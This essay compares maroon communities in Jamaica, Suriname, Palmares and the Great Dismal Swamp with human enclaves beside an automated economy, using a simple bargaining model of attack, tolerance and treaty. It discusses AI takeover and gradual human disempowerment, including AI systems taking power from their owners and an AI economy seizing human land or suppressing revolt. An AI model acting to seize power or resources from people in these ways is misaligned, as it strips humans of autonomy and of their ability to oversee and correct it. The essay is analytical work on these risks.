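# Could human communities stay autonomous beside an automated economy? What maroon history suggests

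## Maroon communities and the prospect of humans sidelined by AI

Maroons were people who escaped from slavery in the Americas and founded free communities, usually in mountains, swamps or forest within reach of the plantations they had fled. The earliest formed on the Caribbean island of Hispaniola in the 1520s, and new ones kept appearing as long as slavery lasted. Colonial governments destroyed most of them. A few held out, and their descendants in Jamaica and Suriname still run many of their own affairs.

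Maroon history may bear on whether humans could govern themselves beside an automated economy. Some researchers expect artificial intelligence to take over nearly all production and most decisions, which would leave an economy that doesn't need human labour. These sidelined humans might try to live in enclaves, meaning communities that govern themselves inside or beside the territory of a much stronger power. Some maroons did this for centuries beside neighbours with far more soldiers, money and weapons. They kept their autonomy, the power to make and enforce their own rules on their own land.

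### Slavery, flight and lasting settlement

A plantation was a large estate that grew a crop for export, most often sugar, using the forced labour of people whom the law treated as the owner's property. deGroot, Christen and Knight, in *Maroon Communities in the Circum-Caribbean*, trace the system to around 1520, when Spanish colonists increasingly replaced the Amerindians they had forced to work with captives from Africa. By the middle of the seventeenth century, several other European powers had colonies on the islands and in the Guianas, on the South American mainland. Planters continued to import enslaved people, and more of them escaped.

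Most escapes from slavery were brief. Historians use the French term *petit marronage* for running away for a few days and returning, and planters on Guadeloupe and Martinique seem to have been fairly casual about it. Others slipped into towns and passed as free. deGroot and colleagues reserve "maroon settlement" for a rarer outcome, a lasting, self-governing community of escaped slaves.

Cuba shows why the distinction between a lasting site and a lasting community matters. It had hundreds of fortified camps called *palenques*, and a single site might stay in use for decades. But a camp rarely held more than 50 people, nearly all of them men, and there was little continuity from one generation to the next.

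The number of people who lived as maroons is hard to estimate. deGroot and colleagues describe them as a tiny fraction of the Afro-Caribbean population at any given time, which doesn't fit well with some of the figures they report. One estimate puts more than 7,000 maroons on Hispaniola in 1546, from a slave population of about 30,000. On most islands the numbers were far smaller. The fortified camp that colonists routed on Antigua in 1687 had 20 houses and perhaps 40 or 50 inhabitants.

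To survive, a maroon settlement had to be remote enough to defend but close enough to other people to stay viable. It needed land for planting and hunting, and some way to trade for or steal what it could not make. It also needed both women and men of childbearing age, which was among the hardest conditions to meet in a camp under siege. Its people needed weapons and skill in ambush, and had to be ready to abandon their houses at short notice. Survival also depended a good deal on how much trouble the maroons caused the slaveholders and how much the slaveholders would spend to be rid of them.

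Four cases come up repeatedly in what follows.

| Community | Period | Rough population | Fate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jamaica | From 1655 | About 1,000 in 1739 | Treaties with Britain in 1739; Britain deported one town after a war in 1795–96; descendants still live in towns of their own |
| Suriname | From before 1667 | About 6,000 in 1738 | Treaties with the colonists in the 1760s; several groups remain highly autonomous |
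| Palmares, Brazil | About 1600 to 1694 | Estimates from 11,000 to 30,000 | Colonial troops destroyed it |
| Great Dismal Swamp, Virginia and North Carolina | About 1700 to the 1860s | Estimates from hundreds to several thousand | Most inhabitants left once slavery ended |

Jamaica's maroons began as slaves whom the Spanish colonists freed when Britain invaded in 1655. They took to the hills and stayed there after Spain gave up the island. Runaways from the new British plantations joined them, sometimes in large groups after a rebellion. In 1690, for example, some 200 people from one plantation rebelled and joined the western maroons. By the early eighteenth century, the maroons had formed a tightly run band in the west and a looser federation of towns in the east.

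Suriname was a Dutch colony with a strip of plantations near the coast and a vast forest behind it. A few hundred maroons already lived in the interior when the Dutch took over in 1667. By 1738 there were roughly 6,000 maroons and 57,000 slaves, and the maroon clans had divided the land along the rivers among themselves.

Palmares, a cluster of settlements in the hills of north-eastern Brazil, was probably the largest maroon community, and it lasted for most of a century. In the Great Dismal Swamp, by contrast, maroons lived in small groups on patches of dry ground in a wetland that few outsiders wanted to enter. They left so little trace that estimates of their number are not much better than guesses.

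Two of these four communities survive, a far higher share than among maroon communities in general. The four are famous partly because they lasted or grew large. Typical maroon communities fared more like those in Antigua.

### How people could lose influence to AI

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how humans could lose influence over the economy, the state and culture step by step, because AI does what they used to do there better or more cheaply. This could happen without the sudden takeover, by a machine or a small group, that worries about advanced AI often centre on. The argument has several premises, and a reader could reject any of them.

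*Gradual Disempowerment* starts from the claim that large institutions serve people tolerably well today for two reasons. People steer them on purpose, by voting and by choosing what to buy. Institutions also need human work and thought to run, which ties them to human welfare whether or not anyone intends it. In an example from Kulveit and colleagues, someone in a rich country can reliably buy a cup of coffee because customers there have money, and they have money mainly because they can do useful work. The economy looks helpful for providing the coffee, but it does so because of that work.

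David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto who co-wrote the paper, made the same point about governments in an interview with Rob Wiblin (2025): "Life can only get so bad when you're needed." Duvenaud thinks Western states have treated their citizens well for two or three centuries because the states needed them. Countries that educated their people and gave them political power, he argues, built better armies and more productive economies, and other countries had to compete.

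The next premise is that AI removes the need for human labour. Once machines do the work, money by default stops going mainly to workers, and consumers' wants count for less because they have less to spend. A government that taxes AI companies and staffs its offices and army with machines has less reason to care whether its citizens are healthy or content. *The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) compares this to countries rich in oil or minerals, whose rulers can neglect the population because their revenue does not come from taxing its labour. The comparison is useful but has known exceptions. Norway has a great deal of oil and looks after its citizens very well, though it was a settled democracy before it found any.

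A further premise is that capable AI could worsen harms that institutions already reward. For example, a media company that profits from compulsive viewing has an incentive to produce more of it, and AI would let the company go further than its human staff could or would.

The three domains can currently check one another to some extent. Voters can tax and regulate companies, and public anger can bring down a government. Kulveit and colleagues argue that these checks weaken together, since AI reduces the human role in all of them at once. Economic power buys influence over law and shapes what people read and watch. As culture changes, people may see less wrong with leaving decisions to machines.

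On this view, the result is a loss of influence that people cannot reverse. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish a relative form, in which humans have a shrinking share of power and wealth but may still live well, from an absolute form, in which they struggle to secure even what they need to live. The loss would continue even if every AI system did exactly what its operator asked, because each company or government that kept humans involved would lose ground to rivals that did not.

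Critch and Krueger (2020) described an earlier version of this idea in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety*. They imagined autonomous corporations outcompeting human institutions until the corporations could sustain and expand an economy without any people in it. Humanity would then have lost what they call its trade leverage, the ability to influence others by offering or withholding something they want. They also thought such an economy's resource use and waste would endanger people by default, unless the leading corporations agreed to protect humans for reasons unrelated to what humans produce.

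The argument depends mostly on its opening premise, which is hard to test. Liberal democracy and industrial economies did grow up around the same time, which fits Duvenaud's account, but moral and religious ideas were changing in the same period. States also support many people whose work they no longer need, such as pensioners, who do rather well in most rich countries. But pensioners vote, and their societies still depend on their children's work. Nobody has yet seen how a state behaves when it needs the labour of almost none of its citizens.

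### Objections to the argument

Some critics accept the trend but doubt that most people would notice much. They argue that an ordinary person today has no measurable effect on the economy, a national election or which technologies appear. Bankers, officials and engineers they will never meet make the decisions, and people still find their lives worth living. It might matter little to them if machines took over those jobs, and cheap goods and better medicine could leave them much better off. The descendants of European aristocrats have lost their ancestors' power but generally live more comfortably than those ancestors did.

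Fernando Borretti's essay *When The Future Doesn't Need Us* considers the power people have as a group rather than individually. A single truck driver who stops work changes nothing, but if all of them stop, the economy stops too. Police can also stand aside during a protest, and soldiers can mutiny. Borretti argues that a group has power when it has material leverage, through either force or work, and can coordinate well enough to use it. Medieval peasants had leverage because they grew all the food, but they were too scattered and illiterate to coordinate. People beside an automated economy would have the opposite problem, because they would be in constant contact but have nothing to withhold. If AI made surveillance cheap enough, they might lose the ability to coordinate as well.

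On this account, keeping a job would not be enough. Borretti accepts that people may keep working as therapists, personal chefs or craft brewers, because customers like dealing with a human. But such jobs would not give them leverage, since even a strike by all the world's podcasters would threaten nobody.

This theory does not easily explain why countries have not become less democratic as their workers moved from farms and factories into services. Borretti's explanation is that the remaining material workers can still paralyse a country, as strikers in France do, and that everybody else benefits from their leverage. Borretti rightly dislikes this explanation for being hard to falsify, since it implies that democracies could look healthy until machines do the last of the material work. Borretti thinks that if the theory is wrong, the most likely reason is inertia, with institutions carrying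 on because everyone involved prefers them to chaos.

The reply still seems right about what the objection misses. The comfortable future in the objection depends on somebody continuing to honour people's claim, through property or transfers, to a share of what machines produce. Individual powerlessness is also irrelevant for a community that wants to govern itself. About a thousand maroons together fought the colony of Jamaica until it offered terms, though none of them could have held off a British regiment alone.

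In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Petr Jedlička (2026) of the Czech Academy of Sciences raises another objection, that gradual scenarios describe a society sliding towards catastrophe while almost nobody resists. In these scenarios, each loss of influence makes the next more likely, but real societies also push back. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers broke threshing machines in the early 1830s. Hollywood's writers went on strike partly over AI in 2023. The workers AI displaces will often be skilled professionals, who may be better placed to organise than the machine-breakers were.

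Jedlička also objects that the scenarios assume roughly the same rollout everywhere. The European Union, China and the United States have different laws and ways of handling unemployment and dissent, so AI will probably spread through them at different speeds and with different results. Fear of what is coming could also change the course of events before the technology arrives. Jedlička calls such a change a "social singularity", by analogy with the technological singularity, the supposed point at which humans lose control of AI progress.

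The gradualists doubt that resistance would help much. Kulveit and colleagues expect a security apparatus equipped with AI to be able to contain a revolt. Past governments could never count on this, because their soldiers and police were people with relatives in the crowd. Duvenaud told Wiblin that protest could even speed up the loss of political rights. A democracy can tolerate blocked roads while most people have jobs to go to. If 30 or 40 per cent of the population were free to protest all day, Duvenaud thinks the state would either restrict them or collapse, and it would no longer have an economic reason to leave them at liberty. Elections would not help much either, because whichever party won would face the same competition from abroad.

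That last point is also the natural answer to Jedlička on national differences. A country that protects its workers from automation gives up some growth and perhaps some military strength. It is unclear how much it would give up, and the amount may differ between a continent-sized economy and a small country.

Jedlička concedes that the machine-breakers had little lasting effect, that a failed revolt can strengthen the order it attacks, and that some futures may well end in the disempowerment the gradualists describe. The critique makes a smooth and uniform decline in human influence less likely, but it does not show that people will keep that influence. This matters for enclaves because a weak community can take advantage of unevenness. The maroons of Le Maniel, on the border between French and Spanish Hispaniola, survived French attacks for decades by crossing to the Spanish side, where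 merchants who traded with them also passed on warnings.

### What it would mean to survive

"Survive" can mean at least three things here: people might stay alive, keep their autonomy, or keep some influence over what happens outside their own borders. It is easy to mistake an argument about one for an argument about another.

Writers on AI risk are mostly concerned with humanity's influence over the direction of events. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) treats the permanent loss of this influence as an endpoint separate from extinction and the collapse of civilisation, one in which humans could remain numerous and prosperous. Disempowerment counts as permanent only if humans have lost their influence and have no realistic means of restoring it. The paper represents the level of human agency as $H_{\text{agency}}$, which runs from 0 for no influence to 1 for strong and effective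 influence. A separate quantity, $Q_{\text{agency}}$, is low when the estimated probability that humans lose their influence for good, given the conditions assumed, is high. A society could therefore have a low level of agency in some year and still have a fair chance of recovering.

Such a scale doesn't measure how influence is distributed among people, which matters a great deal for enclaves. Humanity as a whole could score close to zero while the people of one valley ran their own courts and schools. It could also score well because a few hundred owners directed the machines, even if everyone else had no say.

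Philosophers distinguish "power to", the ability to bring things about, from "power over", the ability to make others act as one wishes. In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, Bales asks what it means for AI to gain power and humans to lose it. The distinction helps separate a community's autonomy from its say in the wider world. Autonomy mostly requires "power to". The community needs power over outsiders only to keep them off its land, though that can take a lot. To have a say in the wider world, it needs power over people or machines that have no particular reason to do what the community wants.

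The maroons' own record on survival, autonomy and influence is mixed. Before 1739, Jamaica's maroons had autonomy and a rough form of influence, since their raids drove planters to abandon estates and kept new settlers out of whole districts. With peace, they gained legal recognition but lost much of that influence. Most of the people of Trelawny Town, the community that fought Britain in 1795, survived, but they lost their autonomy and influence when the government shipped them to Nova Scotia.

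Even the Maroon communities that lasted have had only limited autonomy. *Lessons From Mars—and Jamaica—on Sovereignty*, an article in the anthropology magazine Sapiens, described Maroon sovereignty as compromised at best. It reported that 283 years after the treaty, the Jamaican government had still not officially recognised the autonomy of Accompong, one of the surviving towns.

Maroon history is therefore mainly evidence about autonomy. No maroon community ever gained a steady voice in how the surrounding colony was run, so the record offers little encouragement to people who mainly worry about humanity's say over the future. It may offer some encouragement to people who would settle for governing themselves.

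### Who would run the automated economy

An enclave's prospects also depend on what it lives beside. Writers on AI have at least three arrangements in mind and often do not say which one they mean.

In one scenario, a few humans own or command the machines. Drago and Laine worry mainly about this case. They argue that control over AI, along with capital and natural resources, will come to matter far more than human work, and that states and companies will then lose their incentive to invest in ordinary people. The stronger side would still be human, with human reasons for mercy or cruelty, and an enclave could appeal to or bargain with them much as maroons did with governors. Borretti doubts that this arrangement would be stable and expects the AI systems to take power from their owners sooner or later.

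In another scenario, many rival AI systems run the economy, perhaps still nominally on behalf of human shareholders. Rivalry could help an enclave, because AI systems that trade with one another need some shared property rules. Those rules might also protect human holdings, particularly if they were too small to be worth fighting over. An enclave might also be useful to rivals as a customer or an ally, as Le Maniel was to Spanish merchants. But if competition were fierce enough, any system that left land or energy with unproductive humans would fall behind the systems that took it.

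The remaining possibility is an economy run by AI with no human owner. According to *The Rise of Artificially Intelligent Agents*, an article from the University of Virginia's Darden School of Business, the economists Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz have considered a scenario in which superintelligent machines separate themselves entirely from humanity. Critch and Krueger's autonomous corporations belong here too, although they compete with one another, so an ownerless economy can also be divided. Unlike in the other cases, no human on the other side has any authority, so pity, shame and a common religion would matter only if the machines had something like them.

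Human legal ownership may distinguish these cases less clearly than it seems to. Wiblin asked why people should worry if humans own all the AI, since the profits would then flow back to humans. Duvenaud pointed to the English aristocracy, which held the land and the political connections before the Industrial Revolution but still missed out on most of the new wealth. Kings, too, once owned nearly everything and became figureheads. Duvenaud admitted, however, that he had no conclusive explanation for why humans could not go on collecting a small rent forever.

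These economies could also differ in how completely they had stopped needing people. *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026) separates an economy whose production is automated from one that can also pay for its own upkeep and growth. People might do little of the work and still matter because their savings finance new machines. The dividing line is a "breakaway surplus",

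$$B(x) = \Sigma^E(x) - \mathcal{T}^{\text{full}}(x),$$

where the first term is the saving that capital and artificial labour generate, and the second is everything required to maintain the automated system and keep improving it. When the difference is positive the system can finance itself without workers' savings. Even then those savings may keep some value, and the jobs that remain for humans may be well paid although there are fewer of them. Human leverage would probably run out in stages, and an enclave that made its bargains early would have more to offer than one that waited.

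### A separate economy for humans

A few people have asked whether humans could carry on by themselves. Informal online discussions describe a closed economy of "traditional" people who trade with one another and ignore the machines outside, usually citing the Amish as a precedent. Participants have questioned whether such an economy would hold together without its members continually agreeing not to buy from outsiders who made everything better and more cheaply.

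Size is another difficulty. A village of a hundred people cannot support a specialist in every trade, let alone an antibiotics factory. A small separate economy would therefore be poor unless it kept some trade with the larger economy or took a stock of advanced machinery with it.

Duvenaud comes closest to describing an enclave, imagining a family or small commune that has accepted opting out and lives in great comfort on an acre of land. For a long time the arrangement seems to work and nobody minds. Eventually the machine economy doubles so many times that land or energy becomes scarce again. Others then start to see the acre as an indecent waste, because the same sunlight could run millions of digital minds they consider more deserving. Duvenaud does not claim to know which resource would run short, and calls this one of the fuzzier parts of the account.

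None of the AI writers above, including Duvenaud, draws on maroon history, and no published work appears to make the comparison at length. The comparison is this report's own and joins two previously unconnected literatures, so its conclusions deserve less confidence than either the history or the AI arguments alone.

A major difference between the two situations is that planters needed labour. They pursued maroons partly to get workers back and partly to stop others from following them. This need also gave maroons leverage, because a free settlement in the hills tempted enslaved people nearby to escape. An automated economy would have no workers to recover or lose, so sidelined humans would be free of the main reason colonists had for hunting maroons, but they would also lack one of the main reasons colonists had for coming to terms with them.

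## When a stronger power leaves a weaker community alone

A colonial government that knew of maroons in the hills could tolerate them, send soldiers to destroy their community, or offer them terms. Whoever ran an automated economy would face much the same choice about an enclave of sidelined humans. Only some of the reasons for sparing a weak community depended on slavery, and a simple model of the choice helps separate those from the rest.

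### The three options

The model needs six quantities, all of them measured from the stronger side's point of view:

- $L$ is the value of the enclave's land.
- $H$ is the harm the enclave does if nothing changes, for example by raiding farms or scaring settlers away.
- $p$ is the chance that an attack succeeds.
- $C$ is the cost of an attack, whether or not it succeeds.
- $S$ is the value of the services a treaty would bring, such as catching runaways.
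- $G$ is the cost of the gifts the stronger side would make in return, such as money, goods or a land grant.

For planters, the prize would also include the people they recaptured.

If the stronger side leaves the enclave alone, it gets $-H$. If it attacks, it wins the land with probability $p$, continues to suffer the harm with probability $1-p$, and loses $C$ either way, so attacking is worth $pL-(1-p)H-C$. A treaty that both sides keep ends the harm and is worth $S-G$.

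Leaving the enclave alone is at least as good as attacking when

$$-H \ge pL-(1-p)H-C, \quad\text{which simplifies to}\quad C \ge p(L+H).$$

A successful attack brings the land and ends the harm, so it is worth $L+H$ more than doing nothing. The enclave is safe when an attack costs at least $L+H$ times its chance of success.

Suppose, for illustration, that $L=40$, $H=60$, $p=0.3$, $C=50$, $S=10$ and $G=5$. Leaving the enclave alone gives the stronger side −60, an attack gives 12 − 42 − 50 = −80, and a treaty gives +5, so the treaty is the best option. The stronger side would prefer a treaty to enduring the raids as long as its gifts were worth less than 70.

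Now suppose the stronger side builds roads, finds out where the villages are and buys better weapons, so that $p=0.95$ and $C=5$. An attack is now worth 38 − 3 − 5 = 30, which is more than a treaty is worth. The enclave is as useful and as troublesome as before, but to make peace as attractive as war, it would have to offer another 25 in land, labour or tribute.

### An enclave with nothing to threaten or offer

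Sidelined humans might do the dominant economy no harm and have no services to sell it. Then $H$ and $S$ are both zero, so the economy loses nothing by leaving them alone, and a treaty that includes any gift is a net loss. An attack is worth $pL-C$, so the enclave is safe only if $C \ge pL$. When an attack is almost sure to succeed, this means the land must be worth no more than the cost of taking it.

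| Case | Leave alone | Attack | Treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful and useful, attack hard ($p=0.3$, $C=50$) | −60 | −80 | +5 |
| Harmful and useful, attack easy ($p=0.95$, $C=5$) | −60 | +30 | +5 |
| Harmless and useless, attack hard | 0 | −38 | −5 |
| Harmless and useless, attack easy | 0 | +33 | −5 |

When attack is easy, being harmless lowers the advantage of attacking over doing nothing from 90 to 33. The advantage is still positive, so the stronger power takes the enclave's land even though the enclave has hurt no one.

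Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, reaches a similar result by modelling bargaining between humans and a far more capable AI. Humans have leverage if the AI depends on something they supply, or if they can harm it when bargaining fails. Once the AI needs nothing from them and does not care about them, they can stay as well off as they were before AI only if the share of its potential output that they can destroy is larger than the share of all resources that they need. For example, people who needed 1 per cent of resources would have to be able to destroy more than 1 per cent of potential output. Mohseni assumes that this gets harder as AI improves, because a given amount of damage matters less to a larger economy.

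One objection is that an AI with no need of humans would have no reason to bother them. Mohseni accepts this for an AI that can get everything it wants without touching what humans have. $L$ is then zero, and even a small disadvantage to attacking is enough to protect humans. The disagreement is about whether $L$ would stay near zero. An AI with open-ended goals could use any land or energy it got, whereas one with limited goals might never want a remote valley. Mohseni treats open-ended goals as a premise that could be false.

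Colonists' interest in maroon land changed over time. The French had pursued the maroons of Le Maniel for decades, but they tried harder to settle the matter in the 1780s, after a border agreement with Spain made colonists want to plant there.

Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* deliberately leaves out AI systems that are dramatically stronger than humans. Models of strategic conflict, Goldstein writes, "have no application to humans who step on ant-hills", because the stronger side would lose almost nothing by fighting. That is a good reason not to analyse such a case as a negotiation, but the stronger side still chooses whether to leave the weaker one alone. Most ant-hills survive because nobody wants the ground they stand on, and builders who do want it destroy them without any ill will towards ants. An enclave that was harmless and useless to the stronger side would be in roughly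 the same position, because its survival would depend on whether anyone wanted its land.

### Why harm cuts both ways

An enclave that makes itself more dangerous gives the stronger power more reason to offer a treaty, but also more reason to attack. Each extra unit of harm $H$ adds a full unit to the advantage of a treaty over doing nothing, and adds $p$ to the advantage of attacking over doing nothing.

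The harm a community does by raiding makes a treaty more attractive than an attack only to the extent that the attack might fail. If the attack's chance of success is $p$, each unit of harm $H$ adds $1-p$ to the treaty's advantage, which is 0.7 when $p$ is 30 per cent but only 0.05 when $p$ is 95 per cent. Raiding is therefore a fairly good way for a community to get terms from an enemy that struggles to reach it, but a very poor way if the enemy can reach it easily.

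All this assumes that a treaty is possible, but a government may refuse to negotiate with people it regards as property, or doubt that they would keep their word. Without a treaty, with $L=40$ and $C=50$ as before and $p=0.6$, a community that does harm of 20 is tolerated, because leaving it alone gives the government −20 and attacking gives −34. If the harm rises to 60, leaving it alone gives −60 and attacking gives −50, so the government attacks.

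Jamaica's maroons sometimes behaved as if they understood this danger. They often did not welcome recruits because, as deGroot and colleagues explain, newcomers meant more mouths to feed and a greater chance of attracting the colonists' attention. Cudjoe, who led the western maroons, put to death any follower who harmed a white person without provocation during a raid. deGroot and colleagues cite this as an example of his authority over the band, but the rule would also have given the colonists fewer reasons for a larger war. Britain still sent two regiments in 1730, and the treaties came only after nine more years of fighting.

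### Bargaining and war

In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon worked out the standard theory behind this kind of reasoning. He asked why wars happen when both sides know that fighting will destroy things they value. Suppose two people can split $100 if they agree on how, or each pay $20 to fight for the whole sum with an even chance of winning. Fighting is worth $30 to each on average, so both should prefer any split that gives each more than $30.

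More generally, suppose everything in dispute is worth 1. Side A wins a war with probability $p$, and the two sides' costs are $c_A$ and $c_B$. A will accept any share above $p-c_A$, and B will let A have any share below $p+c_B$. Since both costs are positive, there is always a range of deals that both prefer to war. The result assumes that a true probability of victory exists, that neither side enjoys gambling and that the sides can divide what is in dispute.

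The enclave model fits into this theory with one step of algebra. The stronger side's gain from attacking rather than doing nothing is $p(L+H)-C$. Dividing by the stake, $L+H$, gives

$$p-\frac{C}{L+H},$$

which is Fearon's $p-c_A$. In the first example it is 0.3 − 0.5 = −0.2, so the stronger side would rather get nothing than fight. In the second it is 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.9. A peaceful deal still exists, but the stronger side will insist on at least nine-tenths of what is at stake. Fearon's result therefore promises that some deal is available, which is much less than promising that the weaker side keeps its autonomy. Mohseni makes the same point about AI: bargaining guarantees each side only what it would have if the talks failed, and for humans that could be less than they had before AI existed.

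The formula also shows why poor land protects people. Fearon notes that the costs of war are measured relative to the possible benefits, so two sides with little to gain from each other face high relative costs even if neither expects much damage.

Fearon gives two main reasons why rational sides fight anyway. One is the commitment problem, in which a side will later be strong enough to break a deal and cannot bind itself to keep it. The other is that each side knows things about its own strength that the other doesn't, and has a reason to lie about them. If both people in the $100 example feel sure of winning, each values the fight at $80, so no split can satisfy both.

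deGroot and colleagues report that maroons used various tactics to make their bands look larger, and that planters who put the population of Le Maniel in the thousands were exaggerating badly. The tentative agreement of the 1780s covered 125 French maroons and their Spanish leader. Such a bluff raises the attacker's estimate of $C$ and lowers its estimate of $p$. It could protect a small band for years, though it might also persuade a government to send a much bigger expedition. Bluffing would probably be much harder for an enclave watched by cheap drones and satellites.

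### How well the model fits the history

Most of the survival conditions that deGroot and colleagues list correspond to something in the model. A remote site, weapons, skill in ambush and readiness to abandon a village all raise the cost of an attack or lower its chance of success. In the model, $H$ is the trouble that maroons caused slaveholders, and $p(L+H)$ is the most slaveholders would spend to be rid of them. Trade is a little harder to match to a term in the model. Maroons bought from plantations and sold to them, so some colonists would have lost by their destruction even without a treaty.

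The model does not include two items on the list, land fit for planting and a mix of women and men. These determine whether a community can keep going when nobody attacks it. Cuba's nearly all-male camps, for example, depended on a constant supply of new runaways even when the authorities never found them.

deGroot and colleagues also find that communities with useful treaties had much better prospects of lasting for generations. The model would predict this, but the treaties may deserve less credit than they seem to. Colonists offered terms mainly to communities they had failed to destroy, and those communities were already the likeliest to last.

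The United States offers a better test, because the numbers of treaties and battles roughly measure how often each side chose to bargain. *Raid or Trade?*, the International Center for Law & Economics' summary of a 1994 article by Terry Anderson and Fred McChesney, reports that treaties between whites and Indians were frequent and battles rare until about 1830, after which warfare became the usual way of settling land disputes. Reason's *The War-Treaty Ratio* puts the change slightly later and links it to the creation of a standing army during the Mexican War of the 1840s. Until then, settlers who wanted Indian land had to fight for it themselves or rely on local militias. Over the next three decades, battles outnumbered treaties.

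The timing fits the idea that attacks become more common as they become easier. This evidence is not conclusive, because the settler population and its demand for land were growing in the same years, and in the model a rise in $L$ would have the same effect as a fall in $C$.

### What the model leaves out

The American case also shows that "the stronger side" is rarely a single decision-maker. The army eased the burden of war on settlers mainly by shifting it to other people. Fearon acknowledges that leaders may enjoy the benefits of a war while soldiers and citizens bear the burden, but sets this problem aside. In Jamaica, where an unusually high share of planters lived abroad, the colonial government repeatedly asked London for troops, but some planters refused to help pay for barracks because the maroons had never troubled them. Each group had its own $H$ and $C$, and policy depended on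 which group prevailed. An automated economy with many owners or rival AI systems could be just as divided.

The model also leaves out morality. It includes only material gains and losses, but pity, law or fear of scandal could make a government decide against an attack that would bring a net gain.

The stronger side can also miscalculate. Its decision depends on what it believes about $p$ and $C$, and colonial commanders often knew very little about the country they were marching into. *War Is in the Error Term*, a reply to Fearon, argues that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient. Explaining why a particular war broke out is then rather like explaining why a coin came up heads. Whether a community near the threshold is attacked may therefore depend partly on luck.

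The model's main weakness is that it treats the choice as happening only once. A single successful attack would gain the land and end the raids for years afterwards. The stake of 100 in the first example could stand for 10 a year over ten years. If the stronger side looks forty years ahead, the stake is 400, and a 30 per cent chance of winning it is worth 120, well above the cost of 50. Attacking is then better than leaving the enclave alone, though the treaty is still better than either.

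An attacker can also try again. If an expedition costs 20 and has a 30 per cent chance of winning a stake of 100, it is worth sending, and if it fails, another is equally worth sending. The chance that at least one of ten such expeditions succeeds is 97 per cent. Palmares held off a series of Dutch and Portuguese armies before one finally destroyed it. A community may therefore need both a good chance of winning each battle and a way to convince the attacker that another expedition isn't worth the cost.

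### What a handful of survivors can show

Historians know most about the communities that lasted. Politika's *Maroons and their Communities in the Americas* describes communities ranging from tiny bands that survived less than a year to states with thousands of members. It calls Suriname's maroons the most fully documented case, largely because their descendants have worked with anthropologists. Historians know about life inside Palmares from soldiers' reports, official documents, archaeology and the testimony of a captive under torture.

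This creates survivorship bias, the error of drawing conclusions only from the cases that survived. Even accounts of a single island can have this bias. Cultural Survival describes Jamaica's Maroons as never defeated. That is true of the towns that still exist, but Trelawny Town surrendered.

Looking only at communities that survived cannot show whether terrain made any difference. Suppose 200 communities form, 190 of them in rough country, and only four last. Even if terrain had no effect, all four survivors would be in rough country about four times in five.

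This problem has affected published research. In *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get*, Geddes tested the arguments of three well-known studies in comparative politics on cases chosen without regard to the outcome, and the conclusions changed every time. Including every surviving case does not solve the problem. Waldner and Smith show in *Survivorship Bias in Comparative Politics* that even data on all existing countries can be misleading if the factor under study affected which countries survived. A complete list of today's Maroon communities would have the same flaw.

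The maroon record has a further gap, because colonial officials wrote mostly about communities that gave them trouble. On Guadeloupe and Martinique, officials' correspondence covered only the established bands that did serious damage, usually to crops. A survey of Cuba's colonial records identified 62 camps, but many others escaped discovery. Westmaas points out in Guyana's Stabroek News that courts and plantation ledgers recorded enslaved people's resistance, while maroons often lived in hiding. In an article on the history site Bunk, the archaeologist Daniel Sayers recalled that most scholars "thought I was nuts" for proposing in 2004 that the Great Dismal Swamp had held large, permanent maroon settlements.

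A maroon community that harmed nobody, sold nothing and stayed hidden would be the closest match for an enclave of sidelined humans. Such communities are also the least likely to appear in archives, so we don't know whether there were many that lived quietly for generations or hardly any.

The maroon communities that survived show that lasting autonomy beside a much stronger power is possible. We can't estimate the odds of it, because nobody knows how many communities formed. Palmares fell despite having thousands of people, experienced fighters and difficult country, so even together those advantages do not guarantee survival.

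The best evidence about causes comes from following one community through a change in policy, because the terrain and the people stay the same and officials explain their reasons. In 1734 Jamaica's governor, council and assembly wrote to the king that planters were abandoning their settlements and slaves were continually deserting to the maroons. Five years later the colony made peace. The letter is good evidence that the harm maroons caused weighed heavily with the government, though the officials were asking for troops and had an obvious motive to exaggerate.

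## Terrain and distance

Mountains, swamps and forests made maroons expensive to attack (raising $C$ in the model) and hard to beat (lowering $p$). Much of this effect came through the cost of reach, meaning what the stronger side must spend to find a community, enter its land and hold it. Colonists sometimes found a maroon village, and even burned it, without ever controlling the land around it.

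### How rough country protected people

In 1830 a Spanish officer, Antonio de León, described the fortified camp of Bumba, near Santiago de Cuba, after leading troops against it. In his account, which deGroot and colleagues quote, bushes hid the low huts, which were so spread out that soldiers could surprise only two or three at a time. León stepped into a ditch full of pointed sticks, then came to a steep, overgrown hill with only two narrow paths. People in such camps walked along river beds to avoid leaving a trail, and moved at night when hunters were near. Official reports of attacks on Cuban camps rarely mention more than three captures.

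Soldiers who reached a settlement still had to fight there. In 1795 about 660 people from Trelawny Town, including children, faced a regiment of 1,000 infantry and several other units in Jamaica's Cockpit Country, a region of steep limestone hills. The townspeople knew the ground far better than the soldiers did and held out for five months.

Maroons could also leave. When scouts in Suriname warned of an approaching patrol, villagers gathered what crops they could and replanted them elsewhere, usually on plots they had already prepared. British troops destroyed Nanny Town, in eastern Jamaica, in 1734, but most of its people scattered and built new settlements.

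The same rough country protected maroons less once their attackers found an easier way to search it. Trelawny Town surrendered when the government brought in more than a hundred Cuban dogs trained to hunt maroons. On Dominica, captured maroons told the British where to find hideouts and planting grounds in exchange for freedom. In 1814, after decades of fighting, 559 maroons there surrendered.

### Colonies with and without cover

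Besides the lasting communities, deGroot and colleagues describe colonies where maroon settlements failed or barely formed.

| Colony | Cover | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Suriname | Vast forest behind a strip of coastal plantations | Several large groups formed and remain highly autonomous |
| Jamaica | Mountains in the east, limestone hills in the centre and west | Two lasting groups won treaties |
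| St Kitts | Woods on the upper slopes of an island of 68 square miles | Colonists caught almost all runaways |
| Antigua | One small range of mountains | Colonists routed the main camp in 1687; later runaways tended to leave by sea |
| Barbados | Caves, gullies and shrinking woods | Runaways increasingly left by sea |
| St Thomas (Danish) | Forest until about 1730, and sea cliffs | Runaways increasingly left by sea |

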